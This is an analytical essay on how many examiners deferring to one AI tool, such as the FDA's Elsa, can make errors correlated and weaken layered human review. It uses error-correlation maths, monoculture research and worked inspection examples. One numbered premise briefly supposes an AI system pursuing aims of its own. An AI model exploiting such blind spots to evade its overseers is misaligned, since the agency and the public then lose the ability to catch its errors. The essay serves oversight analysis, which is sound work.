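# When many examiners defer to the same AI tool: how a systematic error could escape oversight

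## What examiners do with AI tools, and how separate errors become one error

Examiners are people who check others' conduct, claims or records for an institution, such as food inspectors, tax auditors and caseworkers who check benefit claims against the rules. A finding is an examiner's recorded conclusion on one case, such as "no violation". Examiners increasingly read an AI tool's output before they reach a finding, and colleagues in one institution often use the same tool.

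Human examiners tend to make different mistakes. One inspector overlooks a cracked seal, another is too hard on an untidy storeroom, and over hundreds of inspections much of the error cancels out. A flaw in a tool they all consult can put the same mistake into all their findings. Critics of shared tools fear that such a mistake could last for years, because no colleague's finding would contradict it. Defenders answer that an agency can test and repair one tool far more easily than it can retrain hundreds of people.

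### AI in US food and drug inspections

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a well-documented current case. Its inspectors, whom it calls investigators, visit places such as food plants, drug factories and clinical research sites. The FDA (2026) counted more than 17,000 inspections in fiscal year 2025.

In June 2025 the FDA launched Elsa, a staff assistant that runs on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Staff use Elsa to read, summarise and draft documents, and the agency was already using it at launch to identify high-priority inspection targets. At first Elsa worked from general knowledge and documents that users uploaded. On 6 May 2026 the FDA released version 4.0 and began to connect it to HALO, a platform that merges more than 40 of the agency's data sources, so that staff can query the data without collecting the documents themselves. The commissioner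 who championed Elsa has since left. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that his acting successor still calls AI a top priority. In November the FDA (2026) confirmed that its staff use AI tools.

So far, the FDA uses AI in inspections mostly before and after the visit. According to Turow's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026), officials told a food and drug law conference in May 2026 that inspections driven entirely by AI remain theoretical, but that the agency searches data for patterns human reviewers might miss, and that a pilot programme on shrimp looks for signs of adulteration and fraud. Officials did not think inspectors could rely on AI in real time on site, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (2026).

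AI comes closest to the finding itself in a pilot of one-day inspections that began in April 2026. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, told the conference that AI helps identify low-risk facilities for these visits. The FDA (2026) had completed about 46 of them by late April, and most ended in "No Action Indicated", meaning the agency saw no need to act. Investigators can still widen or lengthen a visit, and some did so after they observed something significant. *FDA's Elsa at Eleven Months*, by the law firm Sidley, points out that even a one-day visit can produce a Form 483, which lists the problems investigators observed.

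Elsa is one of several tools in the chain. Drug makers send the FDA field alert reports (FARs) when they learn of possible quality defects in their products. One entry in the government's inventory of AI uses, HHS's *AI Tool for Risk-based FAR Review & Decision Support*, covers software that rates the risk in these reports for human reviewers. Another, HHS's *FAR-based Facility Signal Detection Tool*, covers software that groups warning signals into clusters of problems. Staff then review the clusters and can open an inspection.

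In its privacy assessment of Elsa, the FDA (2025) wrote that the tool "does not independently determine final outcomes" and that authorised staff make all decisions. On 1 December 2025, the FDA said more than 70% of its workforce used Elsa voluntarily. In April 2026, the US health secretary told Congress that more than 90% of FDA reviewers use AI tools, as Hogan Lovells reported. Neither figure is specific to investigators or shows what people do with the tools' outputs.

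### Use and deference

Using a tool is different from deferring to it, which means adopting its output without making a judgement of one's own that could have overturned it. *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) includes an interview with an FDA reviewer who uploaded test reports to Elsa, asked questions about them, then checked the answers and found two minor mistakes. This reviewer used Elsa heavily but did not defer to it. A colleague who pasted the same answers into a memo without checking them would have deferred, but the agency would have counted both people the same way in its usage figures.

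The more informative number is the follow rate, the share of cases in which an examiner would adopt the tool's output whether or not it was right. Cases in which she checks a correct output and agrees with it don't count, because she would have rejected a wrong one. The FDA states that its experts verify all inputs and outputs in Elsa. The follow rate is close to zero if they verify thoroughly, but it could be high if they only glance at a fluent summary, and the FDA's statement would fit either practice.

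One of the two ways an examiner can defer wrongly is an omission error, which means missing something because the tool did not flag it. Suppose Elsa summarises a factory's complaint records and leaves out a cluster of complaints about one product. An investigator who relies on the summary has no reason to open that part of the file. A wrong low-risk rating has a similar effect, because a site with a hidden problem then gets one day of attention instead of several. The FDA also plans to use data from the one-day visits to build better risk models, so a mistaken "No Action Indicated" could help the same site get another low rating later. The pilot limits the danger by excluding higher-risk and more complex facilities and by letting investigators stay longer when something looks wrong.

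An examiner makes a commission error by adopting a false statement from the tool's output. The industry consultant David Elder, in Pharmaceutical Online's *Use Of AI In FDA Inspection Activities*, expects investigators to ask Elsa questions such as whether a company's explanation for a failed laboratory test is plausible and supported by evidence. If the output wrongly describes the evidence as missing, and the investigator copies that into a list of observations, the company faces a false charge. Elder treats outputs as signals that someone must investigate, which is the right safeguard if investigators have time for it. An FDA official, Steven Musser, warned at the May conference that an AI tool may report that 100 papers find a substance dangerous and three do not, without considering the quality of the studies. If the three were the sound ones, a reader who relies on the count makes a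 commission error.

Institutions check an examiner's finding through successive review layers. A supervisor may read it, and a quality reviewer may sample it later. These layers protect against an examiner's lapse as long as the reviewers can see what the examiner missed. A supervisor who reads the same AI summary as the examiner is likely to miss the same thing, so three people relying on that summary can offer much less protection than three people examining the evidence separately.

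### Scattered and systematic error

A systematic error recurs in the same direction on the same kind of case, while scattered errors go in different directions and average out. An agency that makes a thousand scattered errors has treated some sites unfairly but can still have an accurate view of the industry. If those errors all go in one direction, its view of the industry is false.

Elsa produced a small, harmless example in its first week. Two senior FDA officials told Al-Faruque that when they asked who ran the agency, Elsa named a former commissioner and a chief counsel who had left in 2021. According to the tool's own notice, its knowledge ended in April 2024. The officials noticed the errors because they already knew the answer. An investigator who asks about an unfamiliar manufacturing process can't check the output that way, and everyone who asks the tool a similar question is likely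 to get a similarly outdated answer.

Systematic errors can also appear after an agency has approved a tool, through drift, which is a gradual change in the tool's accuracy or bias. According to the privacy assessment, Elsa used fixed versions of its language models and the agency did not train them on its own data, so the models themselves would not have changed from day to day. Drift can still occur as factories, products and fraud methods become different from what the models learned.

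Replacing the model brings a sudden change instead. In March, Chew and Yang (2026) described in *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini* how a presidential directive against the use of Anthropic's models forced the agency to move Elsa from Claude to Google's Gemini. They warned that the whole system for finding and summarising documents needed fresh testing because its builders had tuned it to Claude. In May, Athni (2026) reported in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* that the switch had taken place. Neither account shows that Gemini made Elsa worse. But the switch replaced the old model's tendencies with the new one's for all users within a short period, whereas a workforce of human examiners almost never changes its habits so suddenly.

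### Error correlation

Error correlation measures how far two judges tend to be wrong on the same cases in the same direction. It runs from 0, when their errors are unrelated, to 1, when their errors are identical. Correlation hardly matters in a single case, because an unfair score harms a factory equally whether the inspector was tired or the tool was wrong. But it matters a great deal when an institution adds its findings together to judge whether an industry is getting safer, and to decide where to send staff next year and which rules to tighten.

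Take n examiners. Each makes an error that is zero on average and has variance s², so that s is the typical size of one examiner's error. Let every pair of examiners have the same error correlation, ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors has two parts: n individual variances of s² each, and n(n − 1) covariances of ρs² each. Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n². The variance of the average error is therefore

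s²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

When ρ is 0 this shrinks to s²/n, the familiar result that more observers give a better average. When ρ is 1 it stays at s², and a crowd is no better than one person. Setting the expression equal to s² divided by some number of unrelated examiners gives the effective number of independent examiners:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Suppose 200 examiners each visit one plant of the same kind and score its hygiene out of 100, and a typical score is off by 10 points.

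| Error correlation (ρ) | Effective number of independent examiners | Typical error of the agency's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0.7 points |
| 0.05 | about 18 | 2.3 points |
| 0.3 | about 3 | 5.5 points |
| 1 | 1 | 10 points |

A correlation of 0.05 would be hard to notice between any two colleagues, yet it reduces the effective number of examiners from 200 to about 18 when the agency estimates the industry's average. At 0.3, the agency learns about as much from its 200 examiners as it would from three independent ones. If the plants truly deserve an average of 80, the agency could easily arrive at 74 or 86, and relax or tighten its inspections for no good reason. Hiring more examiners does not help much, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. With 2,000 examiners, it rises from 18 to 20 at a correlation of 0.05 and stays at about 3 at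 0.3.

A simple model relates these figures to how often examiners follow the tool. It assumes that the tool makes the same error at every plant of this kind, that this error is as large as a typical human error, and that examiners who do not follow the tool err independently. Two examiners then share an error only when both follow the tool, so the correlation equals the follow rate squared. A follow rate of 22% gives a correlation of about 0.05, and 55% gives about 0.3. Real tools are less uniform than the model assumes. Turow notes that AI outputs can vary from one query to the next, and staff who write their own questions and upload their own documents will get different answers, which lowers the correlation. Standard questions and a common data platform raise it. Athni raises a related concern about HALO, that an error in retrieving or combining data could spread through the whole review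 process instead of staying within one query.

A shared tool can still be worth using under this formula, because a good one also reduces s. Suppose that a tool halves the typical error, from 10 points to 5, but raises the correlation to 0.3. Each plant's score is then more accurate on average, but the agency's average is typically off by 2.8 points, which is much worse than 0.7. However, human examiners share training, manuals and supervisors, so their errors were probably already correlated. If that correlation was 0.05, the tool raises the typical error in the agency's average only from 2.3 points to 2.8, and many agencies would accept that to get better individual findings. A shared error that stays constant cancels out when an agency compares one year with the next, but a new model can change the error and make an industry seem to improve suddenly.

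How worried an agency should be depends on several disputed questions. One is whether examiners defer alike, or whether enough of them reject the same wrong output to keep the correlation low. Another is whether tools from different suppliers fail on the same cases, since a second tool adds little if its errors match those of the first. A third is whether anyone would notice a shared error, since a company has reason to contest a false charge but no reason to report an undeserved pass. A fourth is whether it matters if a skew is accidental or serves somebody's aim. Both kinds might produce the same false findings today, but perhaps different ones once the agency starts looking for them.

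## The argument that shared deference hides systematic error

In the hygiene example, a shared tool made each plant's score more accurate but the agency's average less accurate. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that something similar can happen when organisations compete to pick the best candidates. They studied monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or nearly the same algorithm. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field of identical crops, and most warnings about monoculture concern sudden shocks like this. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without such a shock, while working as well as its users expect.

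### How a better tool can give worse results

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluators or use an algorithm's ranking. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas their human evaluators make unrelated mistakes. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available. They judge the outcome by the total quality of the two people hired.

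If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. A strong candidate whom the algorithm underrates loses both chances. If the second firm had used its own evaluators, they would have judged her afresh and might have chosen her. The same reasoning applies to a committee that must fill two posts. Under the model's conditions, it should hire its first choice, then meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates afresh, even though the new ranking will be no more accurate than the first.

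The theorem needs two conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list must be better on average than the runner-up on that list. Second, the second firm to choose must do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because a less accurate rival leaves better people behind. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally adopt, although they would hire better people if neither did.

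The proof starts from a point of balance. Suppose one firm already uses the algorithm. At some level of accuracy, the other firm gains exactly as much by joining it as by keeping its own evaluators. Let F be the expected quality of a hire when a firm chooses first, using its own evaluators. Let A be the expected quality when a firm chooses second, using its own evaluators, after a rival that used the algorithm. Let H be the same quantity after a rival that used human evaluators. At the point of balance:

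Total quality if both firms use the algorithm = F + A

Total quality if both firms use their own evaluators = F + H

The condition about weaker rivals implies that H is larger than A, so the firms would do better without the algorithm. If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers it, whatever the other does, but their total is still below F + H.

The loss from sharing an algorithm can be small. Kleinberg and Raghavan found a loss of about 4% in an example with three candidates, and in an example with three firms, each firm's expected result fell only from 0.552 to 0.551. A much more accurate algorithm leaves everyone better off, and under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does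 not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that market.

Inspection agencies come closest to this model when they choose which sites to visit. If two regional offices pick sites from one national risk list, neither will visit a dangerous plant that the list underrates. The theorem does not cover two examiners who judge separate cases, since neither takes anything from the other. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) extends the worry to legal institutions that share one algorithm for risk assessments or sentencing, but the theorem does not cover them either, because courts do not compete for cases as firms compete for staff. One of Kleinberg and Raghavan's remarks does apply to examiners. They say such losses may be hard to notice, since they can continue at a low level without a breakdown that would draw attention to them.

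### The same people fail everywhere

If one employer rejects an applicant by mistake, she can apply to another. But if all the employers use similar software, they may all reject her for the same bad reason. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenization. They also extend the idea of monoculture to systems that share components, such as training data or an underlying model, even if the systems aren't identical. They hypothesize that such systems will tend to fail the same people.

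To test whether systems fail the same people, researchers divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were unrelated. Suppose three systems are each wrong about 10% of people. If their errors were unrelated, all three would be wrong about one person in 1,000. If the true figure is 20 in 1,000, the ratio is 20. A ratio of 1 would mean no more overlap than chance produces.

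In one set of experiments, the researchers trained models to make several predictions about the same people. With US census data, for example, the models predicted whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line and whether they had health insurance. The models either all learned from the same records or each learned from its own records, taken from the same source. Across three datasets and four types of model, the models' errors generally fell on the same people more often when the models shared records. There were exceptions, and the difference shrank as the training sets grew.

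The two versions had almost identical error rates, so testing each model's accuracy would not have revealed that one set of models concentrated its mistakes on the same individuals. Comparing racial groups would not have helped much either, because the overlap in errors was consistently greater for individuals than for groups. An agency that approves a tool based on its average accuracy, or on equal accuracy for each group, could miss this kind of problem.

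The results for shared models were mixed. On photographs of celebrities, the failures of models trained from scratch overlapped more than those of models adapted from one large shared model, contrary to the hypothesis. On text, overlap was greatest when the shared model stayed unchanged, as predicted. So a common component often leads to common failures but does not guarantee them, and much depends on how a supplier adapts it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether monoculture raises the risk of exclusion at all.

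For examiners, the closest parallel to the rejected applicant is a claimant whose caseworker wrongly refuses her a benefit after reading the tool's output. When she appeals, the reviewer reads the same output, so the appeal is less likely to correct the error than it seems, and she has no way to know this.

### Slow review and fading scrutiny

Hiring and census predictions differ from regulatory review. The closest application is by Adam Stein, who directs nuclear energy innovation at the Breakthrough Institute, a US research organisation. His *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (2026) covers engineers who review safety documents for nuclear plants with the help of AI summaries, checks and warnings. These reviews take months, and licensing can take years. Stein grants that regulators have advantages over pilots or emergency doctors, because they have time to think, must write down their reasons,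 and have several layers of review that can catch an error the first layer missed.

But slow work also gives reviewers time to form bad habits. A reviewer who finds the tool correct month after month learns that checks rarely find errors, and may start to treat the absence of a warning as proof that nothing is wrong. Stein gives the example of an aid that is right 95% of the time. Its worst failures may come after users have learned that they can usually skip the checks. A plainly unreliable tool would be less dangerous in this respect, because the agency would stop using it.

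If the tool does the routine checks, staff also lose, through lack of practice, the skills they would need when it fails. The agency may still process as many files as before, so the loss would not show in its output figures. When many reviewers share responsibility, each may assume that someone else has checked the tool. Stein cites experiments in which teams did no better than individuals at responding to problems that automation had failed to flag.

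Other experiments are more encouraging about teamwork. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched images for rare targets, either alone or as the first or second inspector in a pair. Second inspectors who could see their partner's marks spent less time searching than first inspectors, but the pairs still found more targets than people who worked alone. A second layer of review may therefore lose some of its value but still help, at least when both inspectors look at the original images rather than an AI summary of them.

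Stein also argues that errors with a common cause in the AI would remain invisible if an organisation reviewed its conclusions only one at a time. Suppose a tool's summaries leave out any complaint that arrived as a handwritten scan. A supervisor who opens one file sees a summary that lists no complaints, as many accurate summaries do. The pattern appears only when somebody compares the summaries with the scans across many files.

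Stein acknowledges that there is little direct evidence. Nuclear regulators do not yet use AI review on a large scale, so he relies on medicine, aviation and missile defence and describes his contribution as anticipatory. He cites a large experiment with US clinicians in which accurate AI raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points and systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. This is good evidence that experts can follow a bad tool, but it does not show that years of document review make them more likely to do so. Stein is forecasting that effect, and the controls he recommends are meant to prevent it.

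### Three review layers, step by step

A simple calculation shows how much protection an agency could lose. The numbers are illustrative, and the calculation considers only cases in which there really is a violation. It makes these assumptions:

- An unaided examiner misses 20% of violations, and different examiners' misses are unrelated.
- The tool misses 5% of violations, and everyone who consults it about a case gets the same output.
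- Each examiner follows the tool 90% of the time, whether or not it is right. Otherwise she judges for herself and misses 20%.
- Whether one examiner follows the tool has no influence on whether the next one does.
- Three review layers consider each case, and a violation escapes only if all three miss it.

Without the tool, the chance that all three layers miss a violation is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

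An examiner who uses the tool can miss a violation in two ways. She may follow a wrong output, with probability 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, or she may judge for herself and miss it, with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Each aided examiner therefore misses 6.5% of violations, about a third of the 20% that an unaided examiner misses.

All three aided examiners read the same output, so their misses are related. Multiplying their miss rates, which gives 0.065³, or about 0.03%, would be correct only if the misses were unrelated. The calculation has to treat the tool's successes and failures separately.

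When the tool is wrong, an examiner misses the violation if she follows the tool, or if she judges for herself and fails to see the violation. The probability that she misses it is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, so the probability that all three layers miss it is 0.92³, or about 0.779.

When the tool is right, an examiner misses the violation only if she ignores the output and fails to see the violation herself. The probability of this is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the probability that all three layers miss it is 0.02³, or 0.000008.

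Weighting the two situations by how often they occur gives

0.05 × 0.779 + 0.95 × 0.000008 ≈ 0.039

Three aided layers therefore miss about 390 of every 10,000 violations (3.9%), nearly five times the 80 that three unaided layers miss. A manager who tested examiners individually would see a large improvement, because each one now misses 650 instead of 2,000.

On these assumptions, the agency would need 22 aided layers to do as well as three unaided ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, derive a stricter limit for AI auditors, using an engineering model of backup systems that fail together. If a shared component can make every auditor miss the same fault, the chance that a fault escapes can never fall below the chance of that shared failure, however many auditors an organisation adds.

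The result depends heavily on the follow rate:

| Follow rate | Violations one examiner misses | Violations all three layers miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 17% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.2% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 6.5% | 3.9% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

As examiners follow the tool more, each of them gets better, but the three layers together improve slightly and then get much worse. The tool stops helping the agency at a follow rate of about 37%. At that rate, an examiner still catches half of the violations that the tool misses, a standard that is possible to meet. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of people who used an AI assistant to check whether court cases met the requirements for a default judgment, the reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes. If food inspectors did as well, a shared tool might do their agency no harm.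 The 90% in the example is an assumption, not a measurement of any real agency.

The argument's other weakness is its assumption that unaided examiners miss different things. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested a similar assumption about software in 1984. They had students separately write 27 programs from one specification, then ran each program on a million test cases. The programs were very reliable, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. People who work separately can still make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem.

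That would change the comparison considerably. Suppose one violation in 20 is so well hidden that no unaided examiner would ever find it, while each examiner still misses 20% overall. Three unaided layers then miss about 5.4%, not 0.8%. If the tool is as likely to catch these hidden violations as any others, three aided layers still miss about 3.9%, so the agency is better off with the tool. However, the original example may favor the tool too much, because it assumes that each examiner decides separately whether to follow it. If a persuasive output convinces either all three examiners or none of them, they miss about 4.6%.

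### Why agreement gives no warning

A shared tool can therefore let more violations through. The argument's other claim is that the agency would not notice, because examiners who defer to the same tool disagree less, and disagreement is one of the agency's main warnings that something is wrong.

Disagreement among peer reviewers can be a warning that their decisions are unreliable. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that about half of the papers accepted at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, would have received a different decision from different reviewers. The organisers could discover this problem because their reviewers disagreed. If the reviewers had all relied on one model, they might have been just as wrong but agreed far more often.

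The worked example shows the same effect. Suppose two examiners each record a finding on the same case, which contains a real violation. Without the tool, one sees the violation and the other misses it 32% of the time. With the tool and a follow rate of 90%, they disagree only 4.5% of the time. The agency's managers would probably welcome this as a gain in consistency, even though nearly five times as many violations escape all three layers.

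*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all 14 are wrong together about once in 20 million questions. At an error correlation of 0.2, this happens about once in 2,000 questions, and at 0.5, about once in 66. The verdicts look the same whether all 14 advisers are right or all 14 are wrong. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that a shared failure can also look like successful confirmation in groups of AI agents.

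An agency cannot work out its accuracy by studying the pattern of agreement alone. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which three AI reviewers pick 200 papers out of 1,000. Unless the reviewers err independently, their choices are equally compatible with human experts accepting all 200 papers, 60% of them or none. Somebody has to obtain the experts' judgements to find out which is true. Those judgements are the nearest thing to ground truth, the correct answer established independently of the tool and its users.

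Repeated inspections do not solve the problem either if the tool keeps missing the same kind of violation. In the worked example, such a violation gets past all three layers 78% of the time. If the plant has one inspection a year and nothing else changes, the violation has a 29% chance of still being undetected after five years. Three layers working without the tool would almost certainly have found it in the first year.

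### The argument in numbered premises

The case against shared deference then runs as follows:

1. The tool makes systematic errors, whether because of poor training data, outdated rules or an AI system that pursues aims of its own.
2. Examiners follow the tool at a high rate, including when it is wrong, and they accept largely the same wrong outputs.
3. Later checks share the error. Supervisors and quality reviewers read the same output, and a second AI tool would tend to fail on the same cases.
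4. The agency gets little other warning. Its examiners agree with each other, it reviews findings one at a time, and few outsiders have both the knowledge and a reason to object.
5. Without the tool, examiners would have made more varied mistakes, and some of them would have caught what now escapes.

Therefore, a shared tool can create a systematic error that lasts for years undetected by the agency's own reviews. It can also leave the agency worse off even though each examiner has become more accurate.

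The first four premises are enough to explain how an error could last. The claim that the agency would have done better without the tool requires the fifth, which is easy to take for granted given how much training and guidance examiners already share.

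## The argument that one shared tool is easier to check than many examiners

Defenders of shared tools first dispute that fifth premise. Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan of MIT make the fullest case in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, concluding that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. Raghavan knows the opposing side well, having also co-written the Kleinberg and Raghavan theorem. The paper is mainly about hiring and leaves medicine and criminal justice to later work. Some of its points also apply to inspectors and caseworkers, but others depend on features of a job market that a public agency lacks.

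### Human examiners already share errors

The models that favour many separate judges assume that the judges err independently. Hedden and Raghavan find this implausible, because people share a culture, information and habits of thought. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent, so an applicant with an accent may meet the same prejudice at every firm.

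*The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023) discusses research in which an algorithm outperformed judges at bail decisions. The judges did poorly with the highest-risk defendants because they gave too much weight to the present charge, a habit called "current offense bias". This was true of judges in general, not only the strictest ones, so a second judge would often have repeated the first one's mistake.

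Inspectors may share habits too. In *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2017) analysed thousands of food safety inspections to learn whether an inspector's strictness depends on the time of day and on what she found at her previous stop. If inspectors are generally less strict on their last visit of the day, a plant that always gets that visit will benefit whichever inspector comes.

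In the three-layer calculation, the unaided layers did better than the aided ones until some violations were impossible for any examiner to see. The result also changes if those violations are merely hard. Suppose that 10% of violations are hard to see, and each examiner misses 80% of those but only 13.3% of the rest. She still misses 20% overall:

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.133 ≈ 0.2

The chance that all three unaided layers miss a violation is now

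0.1 × 0.8³ + 0.9 × 0.133³ ≈ 0.053

For the aided layers, keep the follow rate at 90% and let the tool miss 5% of both hard and easy violations. By the same method as before, all three layers miss a hard violation with probability 0.0475 and an easy one with probability 0.0381. Over all violations, the three aided layers therefore miss

0.1 × 0.0475 + 0.9 × 0.0381 ≈ 0.039

So three unaided layers miss 5.3% and three aided layers miss 3.9%, which means the agency is better off with the tool. The tool and the average examiner are as accurate as before, and only the overlap between the examiners' mistakes has changed.

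Error correlation measures that overlap. Two examiners who each miss 20% of violations would both miss 4% if their misses were unrelated, and 20% if their misses were identical. In this example they both miss 8%, which is a quarter of the way from 4% to 20%, so the correlation is 0.25. Making the hard violations easier or harder, while holding each examiner's overall miss rate at 20%, gives these results:

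| Hard violations one examiner misses | Other violations she misses | Error correlation | Three unaided layers miss | Three aided layers miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0 | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 0.06 | 1.7% | 3.9% |
| 70% | 14.4% | 0.17 | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| 80% | 13.3% | 0.25 | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| 95% | 11.7% | 0.39 | 8.7% | 3.9% |

The conclusion changes at a correlation of about 0.18. The aided figure hardly changes with the correlation, because the tool missed nearly everything that gets past the aided layers. The unaided figure depends on whether the second and third examiners catch what the first one missed.

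*Algorithm v. Algorithm* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) argues that officials should ask whether people or software will work better, since neither is perfect. An agency can't settle that by measuring each examiner's accuracy, because the individual miss rate is 20% in every row of the table. It would have to have several examiners judge the same cases separately, then compare their findings with the correct answers.

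The tool also changes which violations escape. In the example with a correlation of 0.25, about 96% of the violations that get past three unaided layers are hard ones, while with the tool about 88% are easy ones. If the agency sent one more examiner, who had not seen the tool's output, she would catch about 79% of what the aided layers missed, but only 23% of what the unaided layers missed. This is a good reason to think a shared tool is easier to check, because people could see many of its mistakes if they looked.

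This result depends on different violations being hard for the tool and for the examiners. If the tool missed half of the violations that are hard for examiners and none of the easy ones, three aided layers would miss 4.7%. That is still lower than 5.3%, but an extra examiner would catch only a fifth of the violations they missed.

### Noise and bias

A second argument for shared tools concerns consistency. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare judgements to shots at a target. A team whose shots land close together but off centre is biased. Noise is the scatter of the shots. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman gives the equation that connects them:

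mean squared error = bias² + noise²

In the equation, bias is the average error and noise is the typical spread around that average, and both count equally. Kahneman had studied bias all his life before he saw how widely insurance underwriters differed on identical cases, and how little people knew about these differences.

Suppose that inspectors score plants 2 points too high on average, with random error that has a standard deviation of 10 points. Their mean squared error is 4 + 100 = 104. A tool that always scores plants 5 points too high has a mean squared error of only 25. It is more biased than the inspectors but much more accurate for any one plant.

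As in the hygiene example, the comparison reverses when the agency averages the scores of 200 plants. If the inspectors' noise is independent, their average is typically off by about 2 points, while the tool's is still off by 5. However, if the agency discovered the tool's 5-point error, it could subtract it from every score, which it can't do with random noise. Kahneman and colleagues note that an observer who sees a consistent bias can predict where the next shot will land and has reason to look for the cause.

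Real inspection can be very noisy. In 2016, Daniel Ho, a law professor, and Becky Elias, a food safety manager, reported that when pairs of inspectors in the Seattle area visited the same restaurants and scored them separately, they disagreed nearly 60% of the time. Ho and Elias also report that nuclear inspectors' detection rates range from under 10% to over 60%, and that some US judges grant 4% of disability claims while others grant 98%. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm*, argues that algorithms can prevent this kind of unequal treatment but can also perpetuate discrimination in their data. An AI assistant like Elsa would remove less noise than a fixed scoring formula because its answers can vary with the question.

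An agency can also reduce noise without buying a tool. *Does Peer Review Work* describes the randomised trial that included the Seattle visits. For 16 weeks, half the inspectors spent a day a week with a randomly chosen colleague, and managers used the disagreements to decide what to train them on. The inspectors became more consistent, and detections rose by 17 to 19%, mostly because inspectors who had been reluctant to cite violations began to do so.

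The equation also leaves out how hard each kind of error is to detect. An agency can measure noise by giving one file to two examiners, even if nobody knows the right answer, but measuring bias requires ground truth, which inspection agencies often lack. A tool that replaces a lot of noise with a little bias therefore reduces total error but leaves the agency with the kind that is harder to detect.

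The noise argument also weakens the argument about shared human errors. If inspectors often disagree about the same kitchen, a second one has a good chance of seeing what the first missed, so separate review layers work well. A tool has less noise to remove when inspectors all miss the same things. Inspectors could disagree about some violations and all miss others, but a defender of the shared tool can't claim the full benefit of both arguments for the same cases. The Seattle figure doesn't show which pattern is more common, because it includes disagreements about how serious a problem was and what the rules meant.

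### Finding the fault

Suppose an agency suspects that its findings are unfair to small firms. If hundreds of examiners reached those findings separately, the agency has hundreds of people to question. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, point out that people may lie about their reasons or not know them. Reading an algorithm's code isn't enough to tell what it will do, but anyone with access can run it. An investigator can change one fact about a firm and see whether the output changes, then examine the training data and the outcome the designers chose for the algorithm to predict.

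Hedden and Raghavan add that with a single algorithm, outcomes depend on one ranking. When many firms use different algorithms, who gets a job depends on how the rankings interact and which firm hires first, so an unfair pattern is harder to trace to its source.

These benefits depend on legal safeguards. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require institutions to store the training data and every other component for inspection, and they warn that discrimination could otherwise become harder to detect than it is now. Sunstein (2020) and the same co-authors later repeated that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect if legal and regulatory systems change. Good records would also show each time a person overrode the algorithm, but not whether someone who accepted its output had checked it first.

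The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has provided a real test of this argument. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it did not use race to select returns.

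Much of the gap was among people who claim a tax credit for low-income workers, whom the IRS selects for audit largely by software. To find the cause, the researchers built their own versions of the selection algorithm and tested them on nearly 72,000 returns that the IRS had audited at random. The random audits showed what an audit would find even in returns that the software would not have picked. An algorithm that looked for wrongly claimed credits selected Black claimants more often than other claimants, while one that looked for all unpaid tax selected them less often. The disparity came largely from the choice of what to look for, which the IRS could change for the whole country at once.

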